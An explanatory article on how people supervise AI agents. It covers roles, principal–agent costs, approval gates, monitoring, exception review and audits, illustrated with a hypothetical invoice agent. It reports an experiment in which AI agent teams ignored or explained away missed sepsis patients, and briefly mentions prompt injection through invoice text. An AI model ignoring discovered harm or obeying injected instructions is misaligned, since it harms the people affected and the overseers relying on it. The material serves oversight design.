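# Human supervision of AI agents: roles, responsibility, cost and trust

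## AI agents, delegation and what oversight means

Human supervision of AI agents is the work people do to direct, check and take responsibility for software that acts on their behalf. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. This difference matters for supervision because an agent's mistake, such as a wrong payment, takes effect directly, while a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody relies on it.

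Large companies have taken up agents faster than small ones. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said AI now handles at least one task that used to go to a coworker or contractor. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports a lower baseline from a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey, in which 18% of firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026.

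### Using a tool and delegating a task

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use". The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it has finished or needs to ask a person something. Anthropic's example is an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. It reads each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may recognise that it lacks the figure for the cap and ask, although nobody scripted this step, whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again.

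At a hypothetical company, a clerk takes 12 minutes to process a supplier invoice by hand. The clerk finds the matching purchase order, confirms that the goods arrived, compares the amounts and bank details, and schedules the payment. A thousand invoices take 200 hours.

The company could give the clerk a tool that reads the total off each invoice and types it into the accounts. The tool speeds up one step, but the clerk still decides whether to pay, even when an invoice includes a $60 freight charge that is not on the purchase order. Or the company could connect an agent to the invoice inbox, the accounting system and the bank, and instruct it to pay valid invoices by their due dates. The agent might then pay the invoice with the freight charge, hold it or ask what to do, and the company would learn which only if somebody looked. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law article, describes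 this as the difference between "copilots" and "autopilots".

Delegating work to an AI agent also gives it some discretion. The company the agent acts for is the principal. An overseer is a person the principal assigns to direct, check or stop the agent.

Suppose the agent gets 4% of invoices wrong, or 40 in every 1,000. It pays the wrong amount or the wrong account, pays twice, or pays for something that never arrived. The company may ask a clerk to check the agent's work, but every minute the clerk spends on an invoice comes out of the 12 minutes the agent saves.

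### Four activities under one word

Oversight means all the work of directing, watching, checking, correcting and stopping an agent. It includes at least four separate activities, and a company can be good at one of them and very bad at another.

People specify an agent's task before it starts. An instruction such as "Pay valid invoices" leaves open what counts as valid and how large a discrepancy the agent may ignore, among other things. The specification also covers which actions the agent may take. Anthropic's products let users set each type of action to always allow, needs approval or block. The invoice company might let its agent read the inbox freely, require approval for payments above $5,000, and block any change to a supplier's bank details.

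Watching means following the work as it happens, through a log or a live display. A watcher can notice that the agent has paid 300 invoices in an hour when it normally pays 50, or that it has opened the payroll folder. These are reasons for suspicion, but they do not show whether any particular payment was correct.

Verification means establishing whether an action or an output is right. To verify a payment, a clerk must check it against the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record, which repeats part of the job the company delegated to the agent. Verification is usually the slow part of oversight. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat people's limited capacity for it as the main constraint on what an economy can gain from agents.

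Intervening means changing the outcome, for example by holding a payment, correcting the amount or suspending the agent. This requires authority and a working means of stopping the agent, and a person who can spot a problem may have neither. The agent can also prompt intervention by passing a doubtful case to a person, which is known as escalation. Anthropic reports from its own usage data that its model Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, whereas users interrupt it only slightly more often on complex tasks. If that pattern holds elsewhere, much intervention depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, and the agent will not escalate a case when it is wrong but not uncertain.

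An organisation can easily have one of these activities without the others. A manager may see the agent's payments clearly but have no right to suspend the agent. A clerk who finds an overpayment three months later has verified the payment, but can only ask the supplier for the money back. Organisations also differ in whether they involve people before each payment, during the work, only for unusual cases, or afterwards on a sample.

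### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Companies often describe their oversight as having a "human in the loop". This means that a person takes part at some point in a process that an AI system otherwise carries out. The phrase does not specify which point, or what the person does.

Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* lists three common meanings of the phrase. A person may give the system its instructions. The system may hand control to a person at key moments, as OpenAI's early web-browsing agent Operator did when a site asked for login or payment details. Or a person may review the finished work. In the invoice company, the first could be a clerk who starts the agent every Monday morning, and the second a clerk who types in the bank password. Both clerks would count as being in the loop even though neither is looking for errors.

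A clerk who reviews an AI agent's finished work may be unable to find errors in it. For example, the clerk's screen might show a supplier's name, an amount and an "approve" button. If the agent has misread the invoice, the screen shows the misread amount, and nothing looks odd. To detect the error, the clerk needs the original documents, enough time to compare them, and enough knowledge of the suppliers to see what is out of place. To stop it, the clerk must see it before the bank transfers the money and have permission to refuse. A review that lacks even one of these conditions can still produce a complete record of human approvals.

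Survey evidence suggests that AI agents' authority to act has spread further than the means to catch and reverse their mistakes. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, while only 6% reported monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all of their agents. These figures rely on leaders' accounts of their own organisations. The 6% figure also reflects a demanding standard, and an organisation that falls short of it may still supervise its riskiest agents well.

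The phrase also implies that the person judges better than the machine. Axios points out that this isn't always true. An overseer can reject a correct payment, and clerks who pay invoices by hand make mistakes too.

### The principal–agent problem

Getting someone else to do a job properly was difficult long before AI. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. In their usage, an "agent" is anyone who acts for another, the "principal", such as an employee, a lawyer or a company director. The agent may have different interests from the principal and usually knows things the principal does not.

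*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), which applies the theory to AI, distinguishes two ways a human agent can exploit that advantage. The agent may hide information, which economists call adverse selection. For example, an applicant for the clerk's job may not mention that he is careless when unsupervised. The agent may also hide actions, which economists call moral hazard, as when the clerk skips the delivery check on a busy day and marks it as done.

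Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, worked out what this costs. They defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service, and delegate some decision-making authority in doing so. Their subject was the relationship between a corporation's owners and its managers, but they held that the same problem exists in all organisations and at every level of management. They divided the cost into three parts:

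agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends to limit the agent's departures from the principal's interests. Jensen and Meckling used the word broadly to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or that the principal will receive compensation if it does. For example, a builder may take out a performance bond for a client. Residual loss is the monetary value of the divergence that remains, after sensible monitoring and bonding, between the agent's decisions and those that would best serve the principal.

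Removing that divergence generally costs something, so an organisation that delegates sensibly will still accept some of it. More checking makes sense only while it prevents more loss than it costs.

The monitoring part applies to the invoice agent with little change. It includes the clerk's checking time, the cost of keeping and reading logs, and the work of setting and maintaining rules such as the $5,000 approval limit. If each check takes three minutes, checking all 1,000 invoices takes 50 hours.

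Residual loss also applies to AI agents. If the clerk catches 30 of the 40 bad payments, the other ten are escaped errors, meaning that they pass review and take effect. Jensen and Meckling measure residual loss in money, so the number of escaped errors is a poor guide to its size. One payment of $80,000 to a fraudster's account is far more serious than ten overpayments of $5. Residual loss also includes decisions that nobody would call errors. An agent that pays every invoice on the day it arrives has followed its instruction to pay by the due date, but the company might have preferred to keep its cash for another month.

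Bonding is harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent has no money with which to guarantee anything. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, count constraints built into the agent as bonding. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) groups constraints with traces, explanations and records of the agent's permissions, as the forms that monitoring and bonding take. Under the 1976 definitions, though, a payment limit that the company imposes is monitoring, because the company, as principal, pays for it. The closest equivalent to a bond is probably a commitment by the agent's vendor, such as a promise to compensate the company for certain errors. Counting the cost of each safeguard once matters more than whether the company labels the safeguard monitoring or bonding.

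### Where the analogy fails

An AI agent earns no wage and cannot be sued. Two of the main ways of keeping human agents in line therefore disappear.

The first is incentives, such as a bonus for a careful clerk or dismissal for a careless one. Kolt argues that these do not readily transfer to AI agents, because the self-interest they rely on is "arguably absent". Developers might be able to build some in, but this could recreate the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong problem, since an AI agent that fails on an unfamiliar case lacks competence, whereas a disloyal executive lacks the right motivation. The difference is one of degree, as people also fail through honest incompetence, but it affects what an overseer should look for. A clerk who checks an invoice agent's work has good reason to test whether it can read a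 credit note, and little reason to look for a personal connection to a supplier.

Darapaneni and colleagues hold that an AI agent has no interests of its own, but that residual loss persists because of three gaps. First, the principal cannot write down its whole objective, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. Second, the agent acts on information that the principal never sees and might have rejected, such as a false statement on a vendor's web page. Third, the principal sees results but not the actions and reasoning behind them, unless it keeps a record of both. All three gaps apply to invoices. An agent told to clear the queue by Friday may approve invoices with missing delivery notes. An invoice may contain a fraudulent change of bank details, or even hidden text that the agent treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The third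 gap is easier to narrow with an agent than with a human clerk because software can log every step it takes, but somebody still has to read the log.

The other missing remedy is legal. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of US common law that Kolt draws on, an agent must be a person, an organisation or another entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Software has no such capacity. A company that loses money through its invoice agent therefore cannot recover it from the agent, and must bear the loss or find a person or firm that is liable. The lack of legal duties also makes it harder to specify what the agent should do. A human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty, so the principal does not have to list every forbidden act. An employer does not need to tell a clerk in writing not to exploit a loophole in the payment rules,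 for example. A company using an AI agent cannot rely on that duty to cover gaps in its instructions.

Errors also spread differently when an agent does the work. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that a clerk who misreads one page makes one bad order, while an agent that misreads it gets every order the page influences wrong until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent. The invoice agent's 40 bad payments might be unrelated slips, or they could equally all come from one supplier whose new invoice layout puts the tax where the total used to be. In either case, a clerk who checks 50 of the 1,000 invoices at random will find two of the bad ones on average. If the slips are unrelated, the other 38 remain to be found, but if the layout caused them, finding one is enough to trace all 40. Until the clerk finds one, the agent keeps mispaying every invoice that supplier sends.

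## Roles: what the agent may do and what each person does

An AI agent has no duty of loyalty that would cover gaps in its instructions, so a company has to write more down for it than for a clerk. The company can do this by giving the agent a role that states its task, authority, limits and duties. The people around the agent need roles too.

### What an agent's role contains

A clear role states the purpose of the work, the actions and data open to the agent, its spending and other limits, when it must pass a case to a person, what evidence it must leave, and who owns it. For the invoice agent, it might look like this:

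| Part of the role | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay valid supplier invoices by their due dates. A valid invoice matches a purchase order and a delivery record. |
| Actions and data | Read the invoice inbox, purchase orders, delivery records and supplier records. Schedule payments. Do not edit supplier records. |
| Limits | Pay up to $5,000 per invoice without approval. Ignore differences of up to $10 between invoice and purchase order. |
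| Escalation | Pass to the accounts clerk any invoice above $5,000, any larger difference, any missing delivery record and any suspected duplicate. |
| Evidence | For each payment, save the invoice, the matching documents, the amount, the account paid and the reason for ignoring any difference. |
| Owner | Ruth Adler, accounts manager, who can suspend the agent and change this role. |

Under this role, an invoice with an unexpected $60 freight charge goes to the clerk. The instruction to "pay valid invoices" by itself left the agent to decide what to do with it.

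The company can enforce some of these limits in software. If the agent's login lacks permission to edit supplier records, the agent cannot edit them, however it interprets its instructions. Other limits, such as the definition of a valid invoice, only work if the agent applies them correctly.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes between "agency", an agent's capacity to act, which depends on its tools, and "autonomy", the extent to which its designers let it operate without the user. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. The invoice company can therefore tighten its agent's role by taking away a tool, which reduces agency, or by requiring the agent to ask before using it, which reduces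 autonomy.

Some companies already describe their agents this way. Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026) reports that Asana, which makes work-management software, runs agents with scoped roles, shared memory and work that everyone can see. This is a vendor's account of a customer, so it is evidence that the practice exists, but not that it prevents errors.

### A case the role does not foresee

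Suppose a regular supplier sends an invoice for $3,200 that matches the purchase order and delivery record. A note at the bottom gives a new bank account and says the old one closes on Friday. The note may be genuine, but fraudsters send notes like this too.

The role forbids the agent to edit the supplier's record but does not specify which account to pay. The agent could pay the old account, but the bank may return the money and the supplier would have to wait. It could enter the new account number for this payment without editing the record, which would comply with the role but might send $3,200 to a criminal. Or it could ask the clerk, although none of the escalation conditions requires this.

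Two extra lines in the role deal with this case: the agent may pay only the account in the supplier's record, and it must hold any invoice that shows a different account. The company can enforce the first line through its bank. It might also add a general line telling the agent to escalate anything the role does not cover, which helps, but only when the agent notices that a case is new.

The clerk's role also has a gap. The clerk should check the note by phoning the supplier on the number already on file, since a fraudster could have put a false number on the invoice. If the change is genuine, somebody must have the authority to update the record, because a clerk who can only press "approve" or "reject" can block the fraud but cannot get an honest supplier paid.

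### How much the person does

Feng and colleagues classify agents by the role the user plays while the agent works. A user, in their definition, is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. There are five roles, and the user does less in each one than in the one before:

| User's role | Who leads | What the user can do | With the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | Control the whole workflow | The clerk processes invoices and asks the agent to find a purchase order |
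| Collaborator | Both plan and do the work | Edit the plan and take over any task | The agent handles routine invoices while the clerk handles credit notes |
| Consultant | The agent plans and acts, but seeks advice | Give feedback, pause the agent and request changes | The agent asks which suppliers to pay first when cash is short |
| Approver | The agent acts, and stops for consequential actions or obstacles it cannot resolve | Approve, refuse or supply something missing, such as a password | The clerk approves payments above $5,000 |
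| Observer | The agent does everything | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | The manager watches payments and can shut the agent down |

Feng and colleagues vary only the user's role, keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same, to show that these roles are design choices. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator decides what to read and gets suggested search terms from the agent, while an observer receives a finished report. A designer can make even a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weaker one run alone on a simple task.

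The invoice clerk may hold more than one of these roles. The $5,000 limit makes the clerk an approver for large payments and close to an observer for small ones. An observer in the strict sense can only switch the agent off, and so cannot hold one doubtful invoice without stopping all the others.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a 2026 scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five roles and calls for more rigorous controls as autonomy rises. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents these roles alongside another scale that gives similar names to the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale, "AI as a consultant" means a person leads and calls on the AI when needed, whereas "user as a consultant" in the five roles means the agent leads. A company that writes only "consultant" into a policy could therefore end up with the opposite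 of what it intended.

The five roles also leave out people who are absent while the agent runs. Red Hat, a software company, lists ten positions a person can take, including setting goals and limits beforehand and auditing results afterwards. At the invoice company, whoever chose the $5,000 limit may affect more payments than the clerk who approves the large ones.

### What the person is there for

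Knowing that a clerk is an approver does not settle what the approval is meant to achieve. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a law article on automated decisions, identify nine reasons why a regulator might require a person's involvement:

- **Correction:** fixing factual errors, adjusting for unusual circumstances or countering bias.
- **Resilience:** taking over from the system, or stopping it, when it fails.
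- **Justification:** giving reasons for a decision.
- **Dignity:** treating the people whom a decision affects as people.
- **Accountability:** bearing legal or moral responsibility.
- **Standing in:** serving as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
- **Friction:** slowing the system down.
- **"Warm body":** keeping a person in a job.
- **Interface:** helping others to deal with the system.

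Only some of these have anything to do with accuracy, and they call for different powers. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who justifies decisions needs to understand how the system reached them, but does not need the power to change them. If the person is there only to absorb blame, their "mere powerless presence" may be enough. (How the law treats such a person is a separate matter.)

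People usually think of human review as a way to correct errors, and it can make a large difference without making a system good. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person took part, and 44% were wrong even when a person reviewed them. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the effect of review.

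One person can serve several purposes at once, and some purposes are compatible. A one-day delay before each payment adds friction and gives the clerk time to find errors. Other purposes compete for the same hours. Suppose the invoice company appoints one clerk as its "human in the loop" and expects her to catch wrong payments, explain the agent's decisions to suppliers, and sign for every payment so that the auditors have a name. She needs 50 hours to check 1,000 invoices, or three minutes each. If phone calls from suppliers take up 20 of those hours, she has 1.8 minutes left per invoice.

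That is too little time to compare the documents, so she serves none of the three purposes the company gave her. She approves whatever looks normal, and errors get through. She cannot tell a supplier why the agent held its invoice, because she has not read the agent's reasons. She signs every payment but had no real chance to refuse any of them, so it is hard to see what holding her responsible would achieve.

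A larger company could have one clerk check payments, another use the agent's logs to answer suppliers, and the manager take responsibility for the whole arrangement. A small company may have only one clerk, but it can still decide which purpose comes first and set aside the hours for it. Crootof and colleagues describe how US railway regulation requires companies to document their assumptions about human performance so that they can compare them with experience. A small company can do the same with assumptions such as "three minutes per invoice", which may well be wrong.

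### When nobody owns the whole result

The best recent evidence that role assignment matters comes from teams of AI agents rather than people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. In the software tasks, a project-manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent. They repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

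In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, and those treatments alone brought the average across all 100 patients to $1,080. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the experiment measured which they favored.

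Teams tended to prioritise cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. In some runs no coder tested the finished program on real data, so no agent saw the missed patients. In others an agent saw them and ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. To measure this, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent beat the ordinary team by 24 points.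 Once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

They then tried several ways to close the gap. The most useful was a safety lead, a coder agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Another was a safety document, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work and shared with every coder.

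| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught | Share of the gain explained by testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found harm. It seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious, which would explain why it worked best with a lead.

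Having the agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, did not reliably close the gap. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system. A rule that coders must escalate safety concerns to the project manager did not work either, probably because an agent that never tests the whole program has no concern to escalate.

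These numbers are limited evidence. The two targets conflicted, so the lead made teams more cautious at a higher cost, which is not the same as making them more accurate. The lead alone also had uneven results on two of the five models. In a second task, recommending news articles while limiting misinformation, the gaps were only 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for just one model. The document and lead together were again the most reliable remedy. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised teams running on one older model above the single agent's ethics score. Every model came from the same developer, and no experiment used a person as the lead.

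But the same thing could happen with invoices. Suppose a company uses three agents, one to read invoices, one to match them to purchase orders and one to pay. A supplier sends the same invoice twice, by email and by post. The first agent reads both copies correctly, the second matches both to the same order, and the third pays both, so the company pays twice even though each agent has done its part. To prevent this, a person or an agent needs the job of comparing completed payments with orders, and the power to stop all three.

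### Reorganising jobs around agents

Giving people these duties changes their jobs. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, recalls that automation gives people a different kind of work, some of it new, rather than simply leaving them with less to do. This is a central idea of cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that dates from the early 1980s.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. The companies ranged from AI start-ups to law firms and truckers, but they were all Anthropic's customers. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) reports that the researchers chose them for range and not as a representative sample. The interviews are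 therefore better evidence of how companies can reorganise than of how common or profitable reorganisation is.

In *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks that…*, Cawley (2026) reports that one approach in the study was to move people towards tasks that AI cannot yet do. At the invoice company, the clerk might stop entering invoices and instead handle disputed charges, call suppliers and test the agent on new invoice layouts. A job that depends on what AI cannot do needs rewriting whenever the agent improves. Cawley also reports that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. This could affect oversight, because an approval log shows how quickly the clerk works as well as what the agent paid, and a clerk who expects the manager to judge her on speed has a reason to check less.

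*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's employees were turning to "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools that make agents' activity visible. Hiring managers placed more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise, and junior technical positions made up a smaller share of hiring. Anthropic is an AI developer and so not a typical employer, but if hiring shifts the same way at other companies, they may need another way to train overseers, who must know the work well enough to see when an agent has done it badly.

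### Do fixed roles waste a capable agent?

One objection to the invoice role is that it stops a capable agent from doing work it could do. Given the new bank details, the agent might search past correspondence, contact the supplier and settle the matter in minutes, but under the role it must wait for a clerk. *Aligning AI Teams* gives this objection some support. Its coder agents kept to their assigned parts and let through harm that the same model would have dealt with when working alone.

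Srinivasan and colleagues reply that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that goes beyond its scope can cause harm too. Their most reliable remedy kept the existing roles and added one with a wider scope and explicit authority. This suggests that the problem was how the roles divided the work, more than having roles at all.

A role can also let the agent choose its method but limit what its actions can lead to. The invoice agent could be allowed to read whatever records it needs, search for a missing purchase order and email a supplier with questions, but not to pay an unfamiliar account. A role doesn't have to be permanent. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. These would lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings change. A company could similarly widen an agent's role as the agent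 builds a track record, and review the role when the agent gets a new tool.

The objection still has some force, because every case the agent passes to a person costs something. Feng and colleagues accept that involving a person can even make the result worse, for example when the information is too complex for that person to follow. For the changed bank account, the cost is small. If the phone call takes $10 of staff time and always catches a fraud before the full $3,200 is lost, it pays for itself as long as more than one in 320 such notices is fraudulent. For a $40 invoice the threshold is one in four, so the call might look wasteful, unless the company would later send larger payments to the same new account.

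## Supervision models: approval, monitoring, exceptions and audit

A clerk with the authority to stop a bad payment can do so only if they review it in time. Companies arrange this review in four main ways.

Under approval before each action, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. Under live monitoring, the agent acts without waiting, while a person watches and can interrupt. Under exception review, the agent handles ordinary cases alone but holds any case that meets a stated condition until a person decides. Under audit, the agent finishes its work and a person later checks a sample of it.

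| Supervision model | What makes a person look | What the person sees | When the person can catch an error | What the person misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Every request from the agent | One proposed action and the evidence attached to it | Before the action takes effect | Errors the request does not show, and actions the agent wrongly never proposes |
| Live monitoring | The watcher's own attention, or an alarm | A stream of actions as they happen | During the work, usually after the first bad action | Errors that look like normal work, or happen too fast |
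| Exception review | A rule, or the agent's own doubt | The held case and the reason for holding it | Before the action takes effect, but only in held cases | Errors that meet no condition for holding |
| Audit of samples | A schedule and a random draw | The finished action and its records | Days or weeks afterwards | Most rare errors, and the chance to prevent any |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) divides supervision differently, into retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who periodically review logs of students' chats with an AI system, and calls this kind of review "asynchronous". The tutors can correct the system, but only after a student has read the wrong answer.

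### A thousand invoices under each model

In the earlier example, the agent gets 40 of the company's 1,000 invoices wrong. One of the 40 is a supplier's bill of $900 for 100 boxes of gloves. The company ordered 100 boxes, but the handwritten delivery note shows that only 10 arrived. The agent reads the 10 as 100 and decides to pay in full, which is $810 too much.

If the clerk must approve each action in advance, she spends 50 hours on the 1,000 invoices, at three minutes each. If she opens the delivery note, she can refuse the payment before any money leaves. If the request only shows the agent's summary, "100 ordered, 100 delivered, $900", the payment looks fine. She gets no request for a genuine invoice that the agent has mistaken for junk mail, and will probably learn of it when the supplier complains.

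With live monitoring, the clerk watches the agent pay 50 invoices an hour for 20 hours. She has 72 seconds per invoice, less than half the time a proper check takes, so she looks for odd patterns. If the agent began paying 300 an hour, she could suspend it, but if she took two minutes to do so, ten more payments would go through. The glove payment is an ordinary amount to a familiar supplier, so she has no reason to stop it.

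Suppose that under exception review, the conditions in the agent's role lead it to hold 100 invoices, which include 25 of the 40 errors. The clerk can check the 100 invoices in five hours and stop all 25 errors. The other 15 never reach her. They include the glove payment, because the agent treats the invoice, order and delivery note as matching.

In an audit, the clerk checks 50 invoices chosen at random, which takes two and a half hours and turns up two errors on average. The invoice for the gloves has a one in 20 chance of being in the sample. If it is, the company can ask the supplier to take $810 off the next bill. The audit also gives the company a rough estimate of how often the agent fails. Two errors in 50 suggest a rate of 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

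The auditor needs the delivery note as well as the list of payments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they should assess the work while it is being done. In the case of the gloves, this would help only if somebody compared the documents during the run.

### Choosing by harm, reversibility, uncertainty and time

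According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. The paper recommends deciding when people should intervene based on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

The size of the possible harm is the most obvious consideration, and the invoice company's $5,000 approval limit already reflects it. But a per-payment limit doesn't catch repeated small errors from a single cause. An agent that wrongly pays 300 invoices of $40 loses $12,000 without reaching the limit. A cap on the daily total would limit such losses better.

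Whether a payment can be reversed depends on who received it. A regular supplier will usually credit an overpayment, so the company can recover most of the loss after a later audit, but a fraudster will not return the money. The company can also make payments easier to reverse by having the agent schedule them for the following afternoon, so that the clerk can check a sample in the morning and cancel any bad ones.

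Uncertainty is highest when the company has seen little of how the agent handles a type of case, such as the first invoices from a new supplier. A person should approve each of these cases individually, even when the amounts are modest.

Supervision also depends on whether a person has time to act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions. The company then has to do more of its supervising in advance, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes as specifying rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions before the agent starts. For example, software could automatically suspend the invoice agent once it has made 100 payments in an hour. However, an invoice held over a long weekend may incur a late fee.

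Most organisations will therefore want to combine these models. The invoice company might require approval for new bank accounts and payments above $5,000, hold invoices that do not match their documents, set an alarm on the payment rate, and audit a sample of everything else.

### Where to put approval gates

An approval gate is a point where an agent must wait for permission. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, recommends gates for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and any action the user wants to approve.

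IMDA's framework lists payments among irreversible actions, so requiring approval for every irreversible action would mean approving every invoice. Elsewhere, the framework gives a payment above a set amount as an example of a critical step. Using a threshold is more practical for a company that pays 1,000 invoices, provided the amount is not the only condition. A $900 payment to an account the company has never used before should also require approval.

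*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that reviewers do worse when requests are too frequent or rushed, so too many approval gates can make review less effective. People also seem to take some requests more seriously than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to perform a single action. Most single actions are routine, and people may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the gap doesn't prove that they catch more errors in plans. It is still a reason to show the clerk a whole day's proposed payments together, with the unusual ones at the top.

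IMDA advises keeping approval requests short while making the risk clear, and letting the reviewer edit a complicated plan instead of only accepting or refusing it. For high-risk actions, the reviewer might have to write down a reason. A request to the clerk that reads "Pay $7,400 to Harlow Packaging. The bank account is new and nobody has phoned to confirm it" is much more useful than one that gives only a payment number.

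One approval can also cover later actions. IMDA describes how CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reads files without asking but needs permission to change them. That permission lasts for one session, while permission to run a command on the computer can last for a whole project. An old permission may cover something that the person who gave it did not foresee, so CodeBuddy can ask again when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

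Somebody must also decide what happens while the agent waits. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default if no supervisor is reachable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes holding only the steps that depend on the paused action, because people may be tempted to remove an approval gate that blocks everything. While the clerk phones Harlow Packaging, the agent can keep paying other suppliers, but it should not report the month's accounts as complete.

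All of this assumes that the agent asks before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if the agent asks after an irreversible action, the person has been notified but has no control.

### Agents that stop themselves

Agents also stop at points where nobody has placed a gate. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers sampled 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, a turn being the stretch from when the agent starts working until it stops. They also sampled 500,000 interruptions by users. Claude then sorted the reasons into groups, of which these were the most common:

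| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other facts for diagnosing a problem | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
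| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude often stops to clarify what the user wants or to request something it lacks. A similar invoice agent might ask which suppliers to pay first when cash is short, but it would not ask about the gloves, because it would not doubt the delivery note. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

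### How people supervise a coding agent

In the same research, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval, meaning no manual approval of any action, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

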